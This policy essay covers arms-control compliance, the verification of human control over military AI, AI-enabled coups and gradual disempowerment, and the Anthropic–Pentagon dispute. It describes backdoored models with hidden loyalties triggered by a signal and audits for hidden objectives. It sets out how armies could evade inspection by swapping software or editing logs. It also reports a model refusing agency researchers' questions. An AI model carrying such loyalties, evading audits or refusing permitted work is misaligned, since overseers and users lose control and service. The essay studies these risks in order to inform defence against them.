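The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. European members took it seriously. Finland finished destroying its stockpile of one million mines in 2015, and Poland had destroyed more than a million by 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025).

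On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence*, 2025). They did not claim that mines had become less dangerous to civilians. In April Finland's prime minister announced that Finland would leave too. The Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* gives Russia's war in Ukraine as the reason. Russia has never joined the treaty, and its forces have laid mines throughout that war.

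A departing state must give six months' notice. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and MAG, a British mine-clearance charity, listed Finland's exit date as 10 January 2026 and Poland's as 20 February.

The five countries faced strong criticism but no penalty. The UN Secretary-General said he was "gravely concerned". A group of African countries led by South Africa urged them to reconsider, and 101 Nobel laureates, including Poland's former president Lech Wałęsa, signed an appeal. The remaining members met in Geneva that December and expressed "regret" in their final report (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak.

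The case of Ukraine was harder, because the treaty does not let a state leave while it is fighting a war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension and called on Ukraine to "further engage". The wartime rule has kept Ukraine a member but has not stopped it from using and producing mines, including 3D-printed ones, according to the campaigners' yearly Landmine Monitor, as summarised in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

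Poland now plans to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The five withdrawals from the treaty cannot explain that figure, because the first took effect four days before the year ended. Most members have stayed, and Lebanon joined during a conflict, so the treaty still has 162 parties. The only states that have left border Russia, and giving up mines was a greater military risk for them than for most members.

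### Common export rules, separate decisions

The EU's rules on arms exports are legally binding. The Council adopted them as a common position in 2008, replacing a voluntary code from 1998, and revised them in April 2025. A government must assess a sale outside the Union against eight criteria before licensing it. The second requires it to refuse if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the equipment to commit or facilitate serious violations of humanitarian law, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/779* (2025).

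Each government decides for itself what counts as a clear risk. When it refuses a licence, it notifies the others. Another member that wants to approve a nearly identical sale within three years must first consult the government that refused, but can then approve it.

In *Towards a Common, Restrictive EU Arms Export Policy*, Bromley and Brzoska (2008) compared export data under the EU's voluntary code on arms exports. They found that some of the code's values had influenced what governments sold, but saw little sign that national policies were becoming more alike.

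The war in Yemen was a harder test of the binding version. Saudi Arabia led a coalition that bombed Yemen from 2015, and reports of unlawful strikes soon followed. Some EU states stopped or restricted their arms sales to the coalition, while others carried on. In 2016 France, Germany and the United Kingdom, then still a member, issued 85% of the EU's export licences for Saudi Arabia, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. Their large arms industries account for part of that share, but SIPRI also found a significant difference in policy. Germany suspended its sales to Saudi Arabia in 2018, which angered France because French exports contained German parts.

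In *ReArm Europe*, Maletta (2025) sees a similar split over sales to Israel during the war in Gaza. She finds some convergence over the years, but says governments still interpret the criteria in light of their foreign policy and ties to particular buyers. The Flemish Peace Institute had already warned in *Reviewing the EU Common Position on arms exports* (2019) that the credibility of the rules was at stake.

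The 2025 revision did little to change this. Governments that build weapons together "may use facilitating mechanisms" to agree on exports, which are listed in a guide without legal force. One option is to let the country that assembles the weapon decide where it goes. Maletta warns that this would concentrate decisions in a few states with big defence industries and give smaller states fewer chances to object. Export policies could then converge on the least strict one.

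The common criteria have had some effect through national courts. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop sending F-35 fighter parts to Israel because it saw a clear risk of serious violations. In October 2025 the Supreme Court sent the decision on the exports back to the government. A judge can enforce a European rule on a national ministry, but only if somebody sues and national law allows it.

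Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX told Euronews (2026) that once weapons have been delivered, any consequences for misuse are "relatively small, for a short time", even when the arms end up where they should not.

### When a state keeps a rule

A simple condition accounts for much of this record. A state complies when:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

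Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gains 2 by cheating and would lose 10 in trade, aid or standing if caught. It complies if the chance of being caught exceeds 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. At 30% the expected loss is 3, so it complies, but at 10% the expected loss is only 1, so it cheats.

A rival outside the rule makes the forbidden weapon worth more, because a state that gives it up would face an armed rival without it. If the gain from cheating rises to 6 and the penalty for being caught is 10, the chance of being caught must exceed 60% to deter the state. Allies who fear the same rival may also punish it less. If that halves the penalty to 5, the chance would have to exceed 120%, so no inspection system could make the state comply.

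A government can also leave openly, as the five European states did. Suppose that leaving costs 3 in criticism and lost goodwill:

| Situation | Gain from the weapon | Cost if caught | Chance of being caught must exceed | Net result of leaving openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside rival | 2 | 10 | 20% | −1, so it stays |
| Rival outside the rule | 6 | 10 | 60% | +3, so it leaves |
| Rival outside, forgiving allies | 6 | 5 | 120% (impossible) | +3, so it leaves |

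For the government in the second row, if the chance of being caught is 50%, cheating brings an expected 6 − 5 = 1, and leaving brings 3. Better inspection would stop this government from cheating but could not keep it in the treaty. Only a smaller gain or a larger penalty for leaving could do that.

This is also the main reason nuclear powers' signatures matter. Their promise not to threaten members with nuclear weapons lowers what a member would gain from a bomb of its own. The export rules fail for a different reason. Violations are likely to be caught, because governments publish yearly reports on their licences and reporters can photograph European weapons in a war zone, but the penalty is close to nothing. If the penalty is 1 and the gain is 2, for example, a 90% chance of being caught gives an expected loss of only 0.9, which is too small to deter a violation.

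The condition leaves a lot out. Governments seldom know these quantities, and ministers, generals and courts in one country may weigh them differently. It is still useful because it separates finding violations from imposing consequences for them, two problems that proposals for AI rules tend to treat as one.

### A setting that outsiders cannot see

Human control leaves no physical trace to inspect, unlike a missile silo, which a satellite can photograph, or plutonium, which an inspector can weigh. A drone set to wait for an operator's approval looks the same as one set to attack by itself, and the wreckage after a strike doesn't show whether a person chose the target. The same strike can follow a careful legal check or an officer's 20-second glance at a screen.

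A software update can remove the human approval step after an inspector leaves, and another can restore it before the next visit. A state secretly building a nuclear weapon would have to hide factories, material and hundreds of staff for years, while changing a drone's software may take a few engineers one night. Even if the UN weapons talks produce a binding agreement, a member could comply with it during an inspection and break it the next day.

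Inspectors would therefore have to look at records of how an army tests and uses its systems. Four kinds are the most useful:

| Record | What an inspector could learn | How an army could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Whether the stop function worked, and how often the software chose wrong targets | Use a different version in the field |
| Logs | How long each approval took, how many recommendations officers refused, and who changed a setting | Turn off logging, or edit the files |
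| Weapons reviews | Whether lawyers examined the system, and which version they saw | Claim that software which only recommends targets is not a weapon |
| Training records | Whether operators practised refusing and stopping, and how many planted errors they caught | Show the records of the best unit |

Logs would be the most useful evidence, because they are the only records of real attacks. They are also the easiest to falsify, unless the system seals each entry so that later changes are obvious.

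A technical check can link the first and third kinds of record to the weapons themselves. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. Inspectors could record the hash of the version that passed its tests and later compare it with the software on drones in service, without reading the program. They would not need to examine every drone. With a random sample, the chance of finding at least one altered drone is roughly:

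1 − (share of unaltered drones)^(number inspected)

Suppose an army has 400 armed drones and has secretly removed the approval step from 20 of them, or 5%. Inspecting 5 drones gives a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% chance of finding an altered one, which is above the 20% that deterred cheating when there was no rival outside the rule. Inspecting 18 gives just over 60%, which would be enough to deter cheating even with such a rival.

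These figures assume that the army declares all its drones and does not know when the inspectors are coming. With a day's warning, it could reinstall the approved version on all 20, and the chance of finding an altered drone would drop to zero. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so somebody has to test each new version and record its hash.

### Research on AI verification, and why armies object

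Researchers have studied in detail how to verify agreements on AI, but mostly not for weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on earlier studies and 18 expert interviews to describe six layers of verification, from security features inside AI chips to programmes for whistleblowers. It covers large-scale AI development and deployment, which needs thousands of advanced chips in buildings that inspectors can find. A drone's targeting model may run on one small chip, so only the methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing, transfer easily to such weapons.

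*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes an opposing state willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. It mentions autonomous weapons as another possible subject for agreement but focuses on general-purpose AI. An army would need far less money to hide a change in its drones.

Two studies published in 2026 help with parts of the problem. Matlin calls for outsiders to be able to audit the safety case for any wargame that uses language models, and the same requirement could apply to targeting software. An inspector could also give a targeting unit the sort of test that Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets. Neither study offers a way to verify that an army uses in combat what it showed in the test.

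States also have reasons to refuse inspection. They keep a model's error rates secret because an enemy who knew that branches confuse it would cover its launchers with them. Logs can become evidence against the officers who appear in them, so a commander whose staff approved targets in seconds has a personal reason not to keep any. Armies that buy their software may be unable to open it to inspection because the supplier treats the training data as a trade secret.

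These objections come from the fear of being the only side to comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that states may not limit themselves unless they can trust others to do the same, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. The fear is stronger for human control than for most arms limits, since many officers think that keeping a person in the loop slows a force down in battle.

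The Chemical Weapons Convention partly addresses the problem of secrecy by letting a state cover sensitive equipment during some inspections, as long as inspectors can still find out whether forbidden chemicals are present. Human control is harder to inspect this way, because the evidence is in the details an army most wants to hide, such as the confidence threshold and the time spent on each target. But an inspector could check some things without seeing those details, for instance whether every strike has a log and whether anyone has altered it.

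EU governments already have a legal basis for such checks on the weapons they sell. Under the 2025 revision of the export rules, a government may require a buyer to agree to "specific verification mechanisms" before it issues a licence, so a member that exports armed drones could ask for access to their logs. The clause is optional, and a government that uses it may lose the sale to one that doesn't.

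### Rules that work without inspectors

Sceptics of verification can point out that armies follow many rules nobody inspects. Officers learn habits in training, ministries buy what their specifications require, and governments care what their allies think of them.

The best evidence comes from the United States, which never joined the landmine treaty, arguing that it needed mines on the Korean peninsula. Yet Abramson records that it produced no new anti-personnel mines, used them only in one isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave none to other countries until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. It also paid more than any other country for mine clearance. It did all this without a treaty obligation or enforcement by inspectors.

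On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended that restraint with a memo that allows American forces to use mines without geographic limits. The five European states needed votes in parliament and six months' notice to leave the treaty. This suggests that a norm can hold for decades without verification, but that a treaty makes abandoning the norm slower and more public. American restraint may also have been easy to maintain, since the United States fought few wars in those years in which mines would have helped it much.

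The landmine treaty supports the sceptics, because it relies mainly on yearly reports that members write about themselves. Even so, Finland and Poland destroyed their stocks. Because Finland had disarmed, its new mines are not due until 2028, two years after it left the treaty.

Habits can similarly slow the loss of human control. An army that has spent years training its officers to question recommendations, and has bought screens that show them the evidence, will not lose those skills as soon as a minister changes the policy. The West Point cadets' resistance to wrong advice may partly result from such training. But if the approval step is only a software setting, an army can remove it without a delay like Finland's, even on the first night of a war, when it gains the most from doing so.

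## Whether defence bodies can prevent AI from concentrating power

An officer who has learned to question a machine's recommendation can also question a general's order. Rulers have always had to allow for soldiers refusing orders, because nobody can arrest a parliament or fire on a crowd alone. In February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos sent marines and tanks against mutinous soldiers in Manila. Civilians blocked the road, the marines' commanders held their fire, and Marcos fled the country within days. But refusal often fails to stop a ruler. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese army court-martialled him, and his troops entered the city under other commanders and took part in a crackdown that killed hundreds of people at least.

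### How a small group could seize power

Even a dictator relies on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running, so each of these groups holds some power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the think tank Forethought argue that AI could remove this check, because a ruler with AI systems that did these jobs equally well could manage without these people.

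A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on how many people a plot needs. Suppose each officer has a 2% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n officers refuses is:

1 − 0.98^n

If each officer independently has a 2% chance of refusing to take part in a coup, the chance that at least one of 200 refuses is 98%. If software does the work of all but three of them, it falls to 6%. Real refusals are not independent, since people are more willing to refuse when they expect others to, and a single refusal rarely stops a coup. But a lone refuser can warn others, and this is much less likely to happen in a plot that needs only three people.

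Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to such a coup. In one, a leader openly builds AI systems that are loyal only to them. A president could present this as ordinary military discipline, since every drone would obey the chain of command, which the president heads. The arrangement would not look illegal until the president ordered the drones to surround parliament.

In another scenario, an engineer, a company head or a foreign intelligence service hides a loyalty in the system while building it, for example by training a model to behave normally until it receives a certain signal. Every copy of the model would share the flaw, which could also pass to the model's successor if developers use the model to help train it. Hidden loyalties need not reach the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed in barracks. *Preparing for the Intelligence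 Explosion* (2025) adds that plotters could also take over an automated force from outside through a cyberattack.

In the last route, which needs no army at the start, a few people get exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, planning or persuasion. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a handful of trusted researchers have unrestricted use of a next-generation system that the public has not seen. If that system also speeds up the company's research, its owners' lead over everyone else grows while they decide how to use it.

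The weakest point in the argument that military AI could concentrate power is that a ruler needs far more than an army. In March 1920 rebel soldiers took Berlin and the German government fled. Civil servants ignored the rebels' orders, a general strike shut down the city, and the coup collapsed within five days. To make such resistance useless, AI would have to run ministries, railways and power stations as well as drones, which is a much larger change than automating part of an army.

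Naunihal Singh's study of coups, *Seizing Power* (2014), found that plotters win mostly by convincing the rest of the army that the outcome is already settled, and that firepower matters less. AI might help plotters do this, but it might also help the government expose a bluff. The finding applies less as armies automate, because there are fewer officers left to convince.

Automation may also strengthen the check. A frightened conscript may obey an order to shoot, but engineers could build a drone that never fires on a crowd in its own capital, whoever gives the order. Whether AI makes coups easier therefore depends on choices that ministries make when they write specifications, probably years before an army has enough automated units to threaten anyone. No AI-enabled coup has ever happened, so the case for concern rests on reasoning and older coups, and nobody can reliably estimate the probability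 of one. The risk is still a good reason to care about the specifications, since they take little effort to get right early.

### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and states serve people fairly well because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because they cannot function without people. Economies and states therefore have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. In the United States, wages have been about 60% of national income for over a century, and household spending is about 70% of demand.

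If AI takes over most work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. A strike achieves nothing against an employer who does not need the workers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has little incentive to give its citizens a say. Each loss worsens the other, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave people unable to influence anything important, even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. They admit that nobody has a plausible plan to stop it.

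Armies are a likely place for this to begin, because an army that insists on slower human decisions fears losing to one that does not. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* applies the argument to them. Commanders will keep finding AI faster, and perhaps cheaper, than people, and as they hand over more tasks, operations become too complex for anyone to oversee properly. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in a skill once they expect a machine to take it over, which fits a targeting headquarters well. If an army stops training analysts because better software is coming, it may be unable to go back when the software performs poorly. The NATO headquarters that uses Maven could reach this position without anyone deciding that it should.

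Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such scenarios treat technology as the driver of all change and leave out people's reactions. Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. He argues that societies rarely slide towards disaster without opposition, and that workers, voters and governments that see the change coming will mobilise, split and sometimes reverse it. He borrows the military historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a new weapon opens a door and people decide whether to walk through.

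Jedlička is right that conflict is likely, and the strikes and laws that followed earlier waves of mechanisation support him. But workers won many of those fights because factories needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to vanish. Jedlička concludes that more outcomes are possible, some of them violent, and does not claim that people will win.

Oil states are a better test of the claim about taxes. Many governments that live on oil revenue are autocratic, as the claim predicts, but Norway has had great oil wealth for half a century and remains democratic. It had strong courts, parties and unions before it found oil. If that is why it stayed democratic, rules that a country adopts before its army depends on AI may last, but adding them afterwards will be much harder.

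### What rules against coups have achieved

Several regional bodies already have rules on how governments may take power. These rules were written with military coups in mind, and past cases show what effect disapproval from neighbouring states can have.

The African rules are the most detailed. The African Union's founding act bars governments that come to power unconstitutionally from taking part in its activities. The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, adopted in 2007, defines unconstitutional changes of government to include coups, rebellions, a leader's refusal to leave office after losing an election, and changes to the constitution that prevent a democratic change of power. It also bars people who carry out a coup from standing in the election that follows. In West Africa, a 2001 protocol of the regional bloc, ECOWAS, adds "zero tolerance" for power taken or kept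 by unconstitutional means and requires the armed forces to stay out of politics.

| Body | What can trigger action | Who decides | Record up to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union | Coup, rebellion, refusal to leave office, constitutional change that blocks a democratic handover | Peace and Security Council | About twenty suspensions since 2003, none over a constitutional change |
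| ECOWAS | Taking or keeping power unconstitutionally | Heads of state | Repeated suspensions; economic sanctions; troops in The Gambia in 2017 |
| Organization of American States | Interruption or serious alteration of the democratic order | Two-thirds of members | One suspension under its democratic charter, Honduras |
| European Union | Serious breach of the Union's values | All other members, for a finding of breach | Procedure opened twice, no vote |
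| ASEAN | No specific rule | Consensus | Myanmar's ruler kept away from summits |

Between August 2020 and the end of 2025, the African Union suspended Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau after military takeovers, usually within days. By the end of 2025, the deposed government had not returned in any of the eight. Enforcement was also uneven. When Chad's army installed the dead president's son in 2021, in breach of the constitution, the Union did not suspend the country. It has also mostly not enforced its ban on coup leaders standing for election. Egypt's Abdel Fattah el-Sisi led the overthrow of an elected president in 2013 and won the presidency the next year. The Union readmitted Egypt, and el-Sisi held its rotating chair in 2019.

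Despite these failures, the rules may have prevented some coups, but nobody can count the ones that officers considered and dropped. Successful coups in Africa became rarer after 2000, and the new norm may have contributed, along with economic growth and the end of the Cold War. The wave of coups since 2020 suggests that officers do not fear suspension much now, and they may never have feared it.

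ECOWAS has used stronger measures, and its clearest success came through military force. When Yahya Jammeh lost The Gambia's election in December 2016 and refused to leave, West African troops crossed the border and he went into exile. In December 2025, Nigerian aircraft and ECOWAS troops helped Benin's government defeat a mutiny. Both interventions came within weeks of the crisis starting, in small countries where a legitimate president was asking for help.

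Niger was the opposite case. After its presidential guard detained the president in July 2023, ECOWAS closed borders, froze the state's money, and threatened to use force if he was not reinstated within a week. The deadline passed without an intervention. Mali and Burkina Faso, also under military rule, said they would treat an attack on Niger as an attack on themselves. The three countries signed a defence pact that September and announced in January 2024 that they were leaving ECOWAS. ECOWAS then lifted most of its sanctions on Niger in the hope of keeping them, but they left a year after the announcement.

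Like Poland and Finland with the landmine treaty, the three military governments left openly because the disadvantages of staying were greater. A rule against seizing power is especially weak because the people who break it control the government that decides whether the state remains a member.

The Organization of American States has rarely applied its rules on protecting democracy. Its Inter-American Democratic Charter of 2001 allows two-thirds of member states to suspend another member. They have done so once, after soldiers flew Honduras's president out of the country in 2009, and they readmitted Honduras in 2011 after it had elected a new president. The secretary general invoked the charter against Venezuela in 2016, when its elected government was stripping parliament of power, but he never got the votes for suspension. In 2017, Venezuela announced that it was leaving the organisation.

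The EU can suspend a member's votes under Article 7 of its founding treaty, but only after all the other members agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the Union's values. The Union opened the procedure against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018. It closed the Polish case in 2024, after voters replaced the government. Ministers held hearings on Hungary for seven years without a vote. The EU had more effect when it froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's EU funds in December 2022 over corruption and weak control of public contracts. NATO has no procedure for suspending a member, and Greece and Türkiye kept their seats after military coups.

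ASEAN had no rule to apply when Myanmar's army took power in February 2021, and its principle of non-interference was a reason not to make one. Its leaders met with the coup leader and agreed on a five-point plan calling for dialogue and an end to violence, but he ignored the plan. ASEAN has kept him out of its summits since that October, a departure from its usual practice, but Myanmar remained a member and the war continued. Four years after the coup, Myanmar's army took part in drafting the Pattaya recommendations on military AI.

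Regional bodies respond when somebody overthrows a government, but hardly ever when a government frees itself from its own parliament or courts. These cases share that gap, and an AI-enabled coup by a sitting leader would fall into it. If a president spent five years replacing reluctant officers with obedient software, no single event would force neighbouring states to react. The African charter's clause on constitutional change comes closest to covering this, but a president can buy software without changing the constitution.

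### A company that refused

If soldiers and neighbouring states cannot stop a leader from seizing power, the company that supplies the AI might. The best-documented attempt so far by a supplier to restrain a military is the dispute between Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, and the Pentagon. That dispute concerned limits on use, and involved no accusation that the Pentagon was planning a coup.

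The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose and was demanding the same terms from all its AI suppliers. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance inside the United States or for lethal autonomous warfare. According to Clearinghouse's summary of the court record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department on 27 February 2026 to designate the company a supply chain risk. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began to remove Claude from its systems and told other contractors not to use Anthropic as a subcontractor. It also required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

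The Pentagon had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. The results conflict:

| | Title 10 of the US Code | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
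| Effect | Permanent ban on enforcing the designation | Pentagon may exclude Claude from its contracts |

San Francisco judge Rita Lin called the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but barred it from using its other powers to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it in public.

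The appeals court in Washington asked only whether the Pentagon had reasonably judged Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The Pentagon feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the 2018 law does not require a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge thought it did. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version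 of Claude after delivery.

The majority also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority agreed that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before an exclusion, but treated the error as harmless.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's 2026 blog post *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court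 has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). No decision on the petition had become public by early December, so the Pentagon could still exclude Claude under the 2018 law.

The Pentagon has a serious case. A commander cannot plan around a tool that may refuse a task mid-battle. Unlike a company, which answers to its owners, an elected government answers to voters for how it fights. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is most of what a defence department does. The partisan site Freedom Bunker quotes his remarks in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His list is much longer than the two uses in the court record, so the two sides evidently disagree on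 what the terms forbade.

Anthropic answers that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy elsewhere. It argues that blacklisting goes further and exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. OpenAI has taken a middle position. It says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, while its published principles say the role of such companies is to help inform decisions, "not make them alone". Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes both. If OpenAI describes its contracts accurately, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it punished Anthropic for demanding. The contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot compare how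 strict the limits are.

The refusal had a small and temporary effect as a check on the government. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says American forces used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon expected to have all its classified AI work on other companies' models within weeks. The refusal caused the Pentagon about seven months of trouble. It also led to a public argument and two court rulings, which a silent change of contract terms would not have done.

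Anthropic could afford to refuse. It claimed that cancelled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it listed on the stock exchange that November at a value of almost $2 trillion. A small drone company with one customer would probably have signed. A ministry in Southeast Asia or West Africa would have less power than the Pentagon to punish a supplier, so a company's refusal might hold for longer there. Governments in those regions have good reason to dislike a foreign company deciding what their armies may do.

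### Safeguards a defence body could adopt

Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards that do not depend on one company's conscience. Defence ministers could write each of them into contracts.

**Refusing unlawful orders.** Developers can train a system to reject certain orders and then test it with simulated ones, such as an order to detain judges. A general duty to obey the law is hard to test, and a president can make an order lawful on paper by declaring an emergency. A short list of forbidden acts works better, such as using force against a parliament, a court or election officials on home soil. That would also meet part of the Pentagon's objection, since a drone that won't attack its own country's parliament can still fight abroad. However, the appeals court accepted a model's refusals as grounds for excluding its supplier, so suppliers that adopt this safeguard could also risk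 exclusion.

**Authorisation by several people.** Many nuclear forces already require two people to act together to launch a weapon. A ministry could similarly require several people to approve any movement of a large automated force inside the country, or any change to whose orders it obeys. The approvers' independence matters more than their number. In the earlier calculation, 200 officers with a 2% chance of refusing gave a 98% chance that somebody would refuse. Five people from separate institutions, each with a 40% chance of refusing, give 1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%. If the president replaces all five with loyalists who each have a 2% chance of refusing, the chance drops to about 10%.

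**Audits for hidden loyalties.** Researchers have started to test whether auditors can find a secret aim in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and they could examine the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only send the model questions, as is the case for most ministries that buy commercial AI. Real audits would be harder, because auditors would not know whether there was anything to find and a hostile intelligence service might have hidden it. Small states could share auditors through a regional body, provided suppliers let them examine weights and training data.

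Buying AI systems from several companies protects a government from its suppliers. If no company provides more than a fraction of an army's systems, a hidden loyalty in one model cannot give anyone control of the whole force. But having several suppliers also leaves the public less protected from the government. In the Anthropic dispute, the availability of other suppliers let the Pentagon drop a company that had set limits on the use of its models.

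If parliamentary committees or judges could read the logs that inspectors would use to check human control, they could also see who ordered what inside the country. This access would help most before a crisis, when it could reveal that units had begun to take orders directly from the president's office. An army could also give parliament a yearly list of the tasks it can no longer do without software, which would be a rare measure of gradual disempowerment.

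| Safeguard | If the government is the danger | Beyond the defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing unlawful orders | Can retrain the model or change the law | Police drones need a rule of their own |
| Several authorisers | Works until the leader replaces them | Each armed service needs its own list |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Finds secret loyalties, not open ones | Reaches suppliers through contracts, but not models they keep for themselves |
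| Several suppliers | Makes it easier to drop a supplier that objects | Spreads risk among companies, but does not govern them |
| Open logs | Works while parliament and courts are independent | Often stops at intelligence files |

Governments that might misuse AI also belong to regional defence bodies. In a body that decides by consensus, a military ruler can veto any safeguard against military rulers. Even in the African Union, where a suspended state cannot take part in decisions, ministers have rarely wanted a rule that might one day apply to their own president. They have more reason to accept audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties, because these protect them from foreign suppliers and from their own officers. Audits are therefore the easiest place to begin, but this also means that the agreement most likely to pass would protect rulers first.

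Defence ministries also control only part of a country's armed forces. In 2023, Niger's presidential guard detained the president, and its commander took his place. In 2015, Burkina Faso's presidential security regiment seized the government, and the regular army forced it to give up. Police, border troops and intelligence services often answer to an interior minister or directly to the president, and they would be the ones using facial recognition on a crowd. An agreement among defence ministers would leave these forces free to buy the systems it forbids the army to have.

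Defence bodies have even less influence over AI companies. An executive who used an unreleased model to gather power would not be breaking a defence contract, because no ministry would have bought the model. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, where in 2026 the defence department was working to loosen limits one of them had set.

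## What a regional agreement could contain

Defence ministries can agree on how their own forces buy, test and use AI, although they cannot govern the companies that build the most capable systems. Since 2023 governments from every region have endorsed voluntary texts on military AI that include rough versions of most of the clauses a regional agreement would need. The texts contain almost no numbers or deadlines, and nobody checks compliance.

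### Texts that cross regions

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring governments together with companies and researchers. Each of the three summits so far ended with a document that has no legal force.

| Summit | Main content of the text | Endorsing states | Major powers that stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Humans remain responsible for decisions; states should write their own strategies and principles | 58 | Russia |
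| Seoul, September 2024 | Human control over nuclear use; "appropriate" human involvement in military AI | 63 | China, Russia |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Steps for ministries on training, testing, legal reviews and records | 45 by July 2026 | United States, China, Russia |

The first two totals come from GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of an expert commission that the Dutch government set up. Counts for The Hague vary a little, and GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) gives 57 states.

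Support fell as the texts became more specific. Only 35 of the 85 governments at A Coruña signed on the day, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Tension between Washington and its European allies also made some governments hesitate, so the wording only partly explains the drop.

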